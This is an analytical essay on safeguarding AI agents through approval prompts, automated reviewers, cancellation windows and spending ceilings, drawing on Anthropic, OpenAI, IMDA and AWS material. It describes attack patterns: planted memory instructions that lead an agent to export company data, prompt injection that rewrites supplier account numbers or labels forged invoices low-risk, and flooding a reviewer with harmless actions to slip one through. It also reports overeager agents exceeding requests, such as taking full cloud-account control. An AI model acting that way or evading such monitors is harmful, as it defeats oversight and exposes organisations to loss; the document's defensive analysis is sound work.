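Developers probably take more care with their own projects than the testers did with a project that nobody depended on. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study in which 46% of participants said they had ignored a browser warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another study, 36% of people who logged in to their own bank accounts ignored a warning, compared with 53% of all participants, some of whom were playing a role with fake passwords.

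Developers also know their projects. A tester might not realise that a folder contains the only copy of something important, but the person who put it there would.

The testers may also have looked more careful than developers are, because they knew someone was evaluating them and the dangerous command was meant to be obvious. An overeager agent's command is often a plausible step towards what the user wants, so a developer could easily read it and still approve it.

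Reviewers have done much better when bad requests were common. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, for example, people with a conventional prompt refused 45% of the harmful requests. The students in the phone study did even better, but they knew exactly which permissions to refuse, and about a third of the apps requested one of those permissions.

The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that developers catch at work. But developers would have to catch about six and a half times as many as the testers did to match the automated reviewer. If they caught three times as many, they would still miss about 59%. The experiment is good evidence that routine prompts are a weak safeguard, even if the exact gap between developers and the automated reviewer is uncertain.

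Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because fewer interruptions make its product more useful. It reports that business customers who use automated review complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

### How users stop the prompts

Many users avoid prompts by giving the agent standing permission. A user who clicks "don't ask again" may only want to dismiss the current prompt, but the permission also covers later actions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people before a study of permission prompts. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them.

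By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands without asking. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing everything that starts with "python". Python can run almost any code, so a rule that a developer writes to allow one harmless script could also allow a script that deletes a database. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

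62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. OpenAI found similar behaviour among its own staff, a sizable minority of whom let Codex run any command beginning with "python". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that permissions like these reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do.

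Suppose an accounts clerk approves an agent's request to pay a cleaning firm's $400 invoice and clicks "always allow payments to this supplier". If a forged invoice later gives a different account number for the firm, the agent can pay the forger without asking anyone for approval.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the effect clear; some cases involved both. The study covered only reported problems, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to trouble. It also shows why even a careful reader may miss the danger in a prompt. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

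A narrower standing permission can reduce repeated prompts with less risk than a blanket one. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system in which "Always Allow" applies only within a specific boundary. In the ordinary version, one click allowed unrestricted use of the whole tool. In the accounts office, the clerk's permission could cover payments of up to $500 to the cleaning firm's existing account, and a new account number would trigger another prompt.

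### Serious harm under manual and automated review

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model then rated how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, counted as serious.

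Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The manual sessions did worse at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

This doesn't show that automated review caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may have preferred manual approval because the work was risky, and that risk would make manual approval look worse. Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from actions that no person reviewed, since broad standing permissions still apply in that mode, while automated review ignores the broadest ones.

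The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, including six with serious harm. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 260 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions will be 6% and 2.3%, even though the modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Its figures are encouraging but weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands.

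### Handing routine approvals to a model

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to approval fatigue by giving most routine approvals to an automated reviewer. As Anthropic described its system in March, many actions don't need the reviewer at all. The agent can read files and edit code inside the project folder freely, because the user can inspect the edits later and reverse them. Most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to websites, go through two stages:

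1. A fast filter decides whether to block the action, without reasoning about it first. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
2. If the filter would block the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons through it before making the final decision.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer that a bad action is safe. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The reviewer blocked the action after comparing it with the request.

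Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions, share wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions, share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts mistaken blocks among the 10,000 ordinary actions from about 850 to 40, but it lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

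At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, the reviewer would let through about two of the harmful requests and wrongly block about four of the 990 harmless ones. People who behaved like those using Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen would let through a similar number of harmful requests but refuse about 140 legitimate ones. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different kinds of requests, but mistaken refusals matter when an agent takes thousands of harmless actions.

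A mistaken block is usually less disruptive than a prompt would be, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Automated review can leave few decisions for people. In OpenAI's illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the agent can reach. Under manual approval, the other 720 would each have interrupted the user. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those seven and asked the user about the other three.

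Three prompts are much easier to read carefully than 720. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approval fatigue, with each prompt making the user more likely to approve the next one. Asking less often helped, but only if the remaining prompts covered the actions that mattered. The strength of the fatigue was an assumption, and changing it changed which approval policy did best.

Automated review has spread since Anthropic made it a default in August. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps on individual and team plans. Its *Choose a permission mode* says current versions of Claude Code start with automated review on all plans when used in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. OpenAI released its reviewer in April, and by the end of that month most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI went through it.

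### How far to trust an automated reviewer

Willison agreed in August that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. At that rate, if an agent attempted 20 such commands in a year, about two would get through. Willison worries most about prompt injection, where an attacker can keep trying until something works.

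Anthropic had commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test for that danger. The company tried 72 attacks ten times each on several models that could use a web browser. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models at the time with automated review on. But fewer than one in 1,000 had succeeded against those models with review off, so the test shows very little about how much the reviewer added.

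The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of how much review helps. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automated reviewer, so the reviewer seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI updated it shortly after the test, so the current rate may differ.

Another outside company, Apollo Research, tested Anthropic's reviewer with invented attacks designed to find its weaknesses. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The improved version also caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed in a set Anthropic never saw, so it hadn't just learned to recognise particular examples. Because the attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, the 7% doesn't predict how often the reviewer fails in everyday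 use.

In OpenAI's own tests, its reviewer denied 90.3% of invented overeager actions and 99.3% of invented prompt injections. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and can't be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Yan also cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some cases where agents went beyond their authority after ambiguous instructions.

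Willison wanted more independent evidence about prompt injection and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This limits the damage even if both the agent and its reviewer make a mistake, but it also prevents the agent from doing legitimate work that needs those data or tools.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its documentation suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who usually runs three or four sessions with automated review. When the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches to manual approval and checks each review before it goes out.

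People missed 86% of dangerous commands in an experiment that measured quick decisions in the middle of other work. Human review may still be worth recommending, because someone who checks two important changes a day can spend ten minutes on each and look up anything unclear. The experiment doesn't show how well people do when they set aside time for a few decisions they know are important, and Anthropic hasn't published a comparable test of that.

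### Keeping human reviewers alert

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues for redesigning human review to suit people's limits. It claims that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires, because people get less practice doing the work themselves. It recommends that reviewers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. It also suggests grouping related actions so a reviewer can judge them together.

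The paper proposes these measures but doesn't test them together. The phone study gives some support for breaks, since the students regained part of their caution after a day without warnings. There is less evidence that a ten-minute break in the middle of a long session would help.

Another proposal is to plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them. A company would learn more from this than from its approval rate. With 50 payments a day and one bad payment in 500, the accounts office sees a bad payment about once every ten working days. If it added one fake bad invoice a day, roughly one request in 46 would be bad, which might give the reviewer more reason to keep looking. The payment program would have to be built so that it could never pay the fakes.

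After a month, the reviewer would have seen about 20 fakes. If they had caught ten, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, so a company would need several months of results to notice anything but a large decline. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the fakes without getting better at spotting real forgeries. The paper acknowledges that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results to judge employees' performance.

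The paper also recommends removing productivity targets that discourage careful review. If a manager rewards the accounts clerk for clearing more invoices per hour, the clerk has a reason to approve quickly even when well rested.

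## How should the three safeguards be combined?

A company can put a spending limit on everything its agent buys, because a limit doesn't require anyone's attention. Previews and cancellation windows take people's attention, so the company has to use them more selectively. Approval prompts with a preview are best kept for the few actions that could do serious and lasting harm. A cancellation window suits actions that are probably fine but that somebody might still want to stop. Even together, the three safeguards leave gaps, and some faults disable all of them at once.

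### Four dangers

| Danger | Preview | Cancellation window | Spend ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong action | Stops it if the mistake is visible and the reviewer notices | Stops it if someone looks in time and notices | Stops it only if it costs too much |
| A rapid run of actions | Weak, because reviewers tire | Weak once the queue outgrows the reviewer, unless one click can cancel everything | Strong, because it limits the total |
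| A harmful sequence of harmless-looking steps | Weak, unless it also shows the earlier steps | Gives someone time to look back, but no reason to | Weak, except when the steps are payments that add up |
| Harm not measured in money | Can show what the agent is about to send or delete | Works on anything the program can delay | None |

The best reason to have both a reviewer and a spending limit is that each makes up for the other's main weakness. A reviewer may catch a single forged $400 invoice that fits under every limit, and a spending limit caps the loss from a run of forged invoices at 3:00 a.m., when nobody is looking.

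A cancellation window helps against a run of payments only if the queue has a button that cancels everything in it. Someone who notices the fifth bad payment can then stop all the others still waiting. Without that button, they would have to cancel payments one at a time while others went out.

The three safeguards are least effective against harmful sequences of actions in which each step looks harmless. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on using the open-source agent OpenClaw safely, gives the example of an attacker who plants two instructions in an agent's long-term memory. One tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place whenever it prepares a financial report. The other tells it to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each instruction looks routine, but together they make the agent send the company's data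 to the attacker the next time it writes a report.

A preview of the first step would show files moving between internal folders. A preview of the second would show a backup, which a reviewer might well approve, and a ten-minute cancellation window would probably not change their mind. The export might also be free, in which case a spending limit would not stop it.

A restriction on where data can go would stop the export. IMDA recommends sending all of an agent's outgoing traffic through a separate program that controls which outside services the agent may contact. That program would block the export even if nobody recognised the pattern.

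### Sorting actions by reversibility and size of loss

The company can choose safeguards by asking whether it could undo an action and how much it would lose if the action were wrong. If the company can pay to fix a mistake, its loss is the cost of the fix, not the purchase price. A $1,800 printer that the shop will take back for a $50 fee is a small risk.

| | Small loss | Large loss |
|---|---|---|
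| The company can restore the old state | Filing an invoice: act without asking, and check a sample later | Deleting 12 suppliers: save a copy, preview the exact rows and ask |
| The company can put it right at a known cost | Buying a returnable printer: act within a ceiling | Booking a venue with a $1,500 cancellation fee: preview and ask |
| The company can't count on undoing it | Paying $400 to a known account: hold for 10 minutes within a ceiling, then release | Paying a new account or emailing the payroll: preview, ask, and cancel if nobody answers |

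Dayos, a company that automates office software, sorted its own IT requests in a similar way, according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It scored each kind of request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. For another 30%, such as correcting how two programs exchange data, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and releases to live systems.

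Dayos treats everything in the largest group as fully reversible, which seems too generous. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but by then the person may already have read files they shouldn't have seen. Dayos audits a sample of these requests biweekly, so a mistake could stand for days or never turn up in the sample. The agent asks the person who made the request to confirm its proposal, but that wouldn't stop an impostor trying to reset a colleague's password.

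People may also disagree about which group an action belongs in. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 actions by a coding agent while playing three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among all three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Because a model played all three reviewers, the result can't show how much an accounts team would disagree. But it is a reason for a company to write its rules down instead of leaving each reviewer to decide what counts as risky.

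### The accounts agent under all three

Suppose the company requires someone to approve a preview of every payment and then holds each one for 10 minutes. Let q₁ be the chance that the reviewer catches a bad payment in the preview, w the chance that someone looks at it again during the hold, and q₂ the chance that this person catches a payment the preview check missed. The share of bad payments that get through is:

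(1 − q₁)(1 − wq₂)

If the preview check catches half of bad payments, q₁ is 0.5. With the response times assumed earlier for the accounts office, w is about 0.39. The result then depends on q₂, which depends on who does the second check.

| Who looks during the hold | Chance of catching what the preview check missed | Bad payments that get through |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague who judges the payment afresh | 50% | 40% |
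| The person who already approved it | 10% | 48% |
| Nobody | 0% | 50% |

If a colleague reviews held payments and catches half of the bad ones they look at, the hold stops about 20% of the bad payments that remain. If the person who approved the payments reviews them again and catches only 10%, the hold stops about 4%, since someone who has just approved a forged invoice will probably find it just as convincing five minutes later. The 50% and 10% are invented, but a colleague should still catch more of any kind of mistake that looks the same both times. The original approver would do better with mistakes that new information reveals, such as a duplicate payment they remember later.

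The hold also has to save more than it costs. If one payment in 500 is bad, the office makes about 25 bad payments in a year of 250 working days, and the preview check stops half of them. A second check during the hold would save about another $1,000 a year if a colleague did it, but about $200 if the person who checked the preview did. At the earlier assumed cost of half a cent a minute, the delay costs $625 a year. So the hold is worth having if a colleague does the second check, but if the same person does both, the window formula gives a best length of zero.

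The $25,000 daily ceiling doesn't change any of the percentages in the table, because each forged $400 invoice fits under it. But it does limit how many of them the agent can pay in a day. If the agent has paid nothing else that day, the ceiling stops it after 62 forged invoices, a loss of $24,800. If the agent has already paid its usual $20,000, the ceiling stops it after 12.

A ceiling protects more when the company knows in advance what the total should be. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling equal to the base salaries plus a margin, and separate hardware blocks any transfer above it. Invoices vary too much to set a ceiling this closely, although rent and cleaning bills might allow it. A correct payroll total could still include a salary sent to the wrong account, so the agent also cross-checks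 account details.

The payment program should check the spending limits before it shows anyone a preview, so that nobody wastes time on a payment it would refuse. It should then reserve the money, ask for approval if the payment needs it, start the cancellation window, and check everything again before releasing the payment.

### Safeguards that fail together

A second check adds much less if it misses the same mistakes as the first, and using a different kind of checker doesn't always prevent this. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people caught very few of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer had missed. A second reviewer adds more if they use different evidence, for example by calling the supplier while the payment is on hold.

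Several checks can also rely on the same bad data. Suppose the agent can edit supplier records, and a prompt injection makes it replace the cleaning firm's stored account number with a forger's. The next payment's preview will show that the invoice and the record match. The payment program will treat the account as familiar and apply the short hold and the cleaning firm's usual monthly limit. All these checks will work as designed, and the money will go to the forger. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey of computer-use agents that a failure may not become visible where it began. A change to an account number therefore needs at least as much protection as a large payment.

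The sorting can fail in the same way if a model does it. A company might ask a model to read each invoice and decide whether the payment is routine. An attacker could then write a line in the invoice that gets the model to label the payment low-risk, so the payment skips the preview and the long hold. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns against relying on a model that has read the same untrusted material as the request, and recommends fixed rules for the final decision. The wording of an invoice can't influence a rule such as "the account number has not changed in 90 days."

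All three safeguards may also depend on one payment program. If the agent gets the key to the company's bank account, it can bypass all three. IMDA recommends running critical controls, such as the off switch and the logs, on a separate layer that the agent cannot reach or change. For the accounts office, a daily limit set at the bank would be a better backup than another limit in the payment program, because it would still work if that program had a fault.

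The company can find some of these faults by trying to cause them. IMDA suggests asking an agent to "clean up the folder" and checking that it pauses, shows a preview, and waits for approval before it deletes anything. It also suggests testing how the agent handles long tasks and what it does after a refusal. In the accounts office, a tester could submit a payment for $2,001, cancel another in the ninth minute of its hold, and change a supplier's account number just before an invoice arrives. These tests show whether the controls work, but not whether a reviewer would notice a convincing forgery.

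### A model of a reviewer who gets tired

Sending more actions to a reviewer can let more harm through, at least in a simulation by Turan. A program gave each of the 125 coding actions a risk score from 0 to 100. It allowed those below a chosen threshold and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action was:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 max(0, load − C))

The load is the number of actions the reviewer has received so far, and C is the number they can handle before they begin to tire. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. Each further action lowers the chance of catching a dangerous one by two percentage points, to 50% at the 50th action. From the 65th onwards, the chance stays at 20%.

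Turan then varied the threshold to find how many actions the program should send.

| Capacity C | Share of actions sent at the best setting | Danger getting through at that setting | Danger getting through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the program sends too few actions to the reviewer, it allows some dangerous ones itself, but if it sends too many, the reviewer is already tired when the dangerous ones arrive. Turan weighted the worst missed actions 50 times as heavily as a needless request, and with a reviewer who never tired, the best policy under that weighting was to send almost everything.

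These figures come from a simulation, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. As Turan acknowledges, the advantage of reviewing only some actions follows largely from that assumption. The exact percentages also depend on the order of the actions. If the dangerous ones were spread evenly through the list, then under the formula a reviewer who sees everything would let only a little over half of them through when C is 25. The reported figure is 57%, so they probably came somewhat late in the list.

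The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike real reviewers. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. If the whole curve were scaled down to start at 17%, about 90% of the danger would get through at C = 25 with the best setting, and about 93% with everything sent for review. Reviewing less would still be slightly better, but neither policy would give much protection.

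The model is more useful for working out when a company should review fewer payments. Suppose the accounts office's reviewer tires as in the formula, with C = 25, and bad payments are equally likely at any time of day. Someone who checks all 50 payments will miss about 13% of the bad ones. Someone who checks only 25 will catch every bad payment among them but miss all those in the other 25. Checking 25 is therefore better only if the sorting rule leaves less than about 13% of bad payments in the unchecked half, whereas choosing at random would leave 50% there.

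So fewer reviews help only if the company can tell which payments are worth reviewing. A program can easily detect a changed account number, a new supplier or an unusually large amount, and forged invoices probably have at least one of these more often than genuine ones do. People spent 33 seconds on Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen, and giving all 50 daily payments that long would take 27.5 minutes. If these rules picked out five payments a day, the reviewer could spend more than five minutes on each in the same total time.

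An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the program sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. With 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time at either rate.

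Anyone can send the accounts office an invoice, so a forger could start with dozens of small, plausible ones from made-up suppliers. Limiting how many new suppliers the reviewer sees each day, and holding the rest until the next day, would make this less effective. The limit would also delay genuine new suppliers, but it should not apply to suppliers the company already knows.

### What laws and official guidance ask for

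The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, and override or reverse its output. People must also be able to stop the system with a button or similar control that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

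Stopping an agent with a queue of held actions leaves it in a "safe state" only if the queue is frozen too. If someone presses stop and the accounts agent's model shuts down while the payment program keeps counting down, the payments will still go out.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in listed sensitive areas, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates don't depend on when the standards appear. A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

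The listed areas include recruitment, creditworthiness, education and some kinds of insurance. Article 14 would probably apply to an agent that ranks job applicants but not to the accounts agent, because paying suppliers isn't a listed area.

Article 14 also requires that reviewers be able to stay aware of automation bias. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. That seems right for approval prompts, since a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still have 50 requests to answer in a morning. The Act requires two reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where they must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

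The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a report on AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) consider it impossible for people to approve every action in long tasks. They recommend human decisions at set points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. People should be able to pause, redirect and stop an agent, and reverse its actions, through controls that it can't tamper with. Whoever controls the system in which the agent works should also be responsible for undoing its effects, because stopping an agent doesn't repair what it has already done.

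Bengio and colleagues also describe responses between letting an agent carry on and shutting it down. A company might first slow the agent's tool calls, then cut off its access to sensitive systems, and turn it off only if that fails. The accounts office could similarly halve the daily cap when a reviewer finds one forgery and freeze all payments after three.

Requiring fewer approvals for an agent with a good record makes sense if the concern is honest mistakes. It is riskier if the concern is attackers, because a year of correct payments is little evidence of how the agent will respond to its first well-made forgery.

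Singapore's government framework, from IMDA, is the most specific of the three about when an agent should ask first. It lists high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has asked to be consulted about. It also tells companies to deny an action by default if the reviewer can't be reached. The framework is voluntary and still changing. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reported in October that the government was reviewing its safeguards for agents. A week later, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), IMDA announced a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for testing companies.

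AWS gives the most practical instructions. An agent can read data freely, but one reviewer must approve low-risk changes, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the program should ask someone else or fall back on a safe choice, normally blocking the action.

| Guidance | When a person decides | If nobody answers | What it does about inattentive reviewers |
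|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Depends on risk, autonomy and setting | No rule | Requires that they can stay aware of automation bias |
| Singapore Consensus | At points chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity | No rule | Suggests reviewing in batches, help from AI, and fewer approvals for reliable agents |
| IMDA's framework | For high-stakes, irreversible, unusual or user-chosen actions | Deny | Suggests training, and tracking refusals and response times |
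| AWS | For all changes, with stricter approval for riskier ones | Ask someone else or use a safe fallback, normally blocking | Suggests reviewing fewer actions and allowing narrow standing approvals |

All four make oversight depend on risk and recognise that reviewers can become too trusting or too tired. But some of the advice, applied literally, would tire them further. IMDA gives "making payments" as an example of an irreversible action that may need approval, and AWS puts financial transactions in its stricter group. The accounts agent would then need approval for all 50 payments a day, and both IMDA and AWS warn about this kind of routine clicking.

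AWS suggests narrow standing approvals as a partial solution, which could cover routine payments to the cleaning firm's existing account. For riskier actions, AWS would either disallow standing approvals or have someone reconfirm them at regular intervals. It rules out approvals that cover every action of one type, such as all payments to anyone.

The accounts office also doesn't need to block small payments when nobody answers, since the expected loss from releasing one unchecked is only 80 cents by the earlier estimate. A company could follow IMDA's and AWS's rule for everything in the bottom right corner of the sorting table, but release small routine payments by default.

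IMDA and AWS also differ on what to show a reviewer. IMDA wants requests to be short and clear, without long logs. AWS wants the reviewer to have the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences, with the key points highlighted. A company can do both by putting the few facts that matter on the main screen and the rest a click away. But few people click, so the company has to choose those facts well. For a payment, the main screen should probably show the old and new account numbers but not the agent's reasoning.

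None of the four gives a length for a cancellation window, an amount for a ceiling, or a number of approvals one person can handle in a day. IMDA suggests watching for reviewers who rarely refuse anything, but gives no threshold. Even a careful reviewer will refuse very little when nearly every payment is good. The company would have to set these numbers from its own records, such as how soon people open held payments, how many planted fakes they catch, and how much each supplier normally charges.
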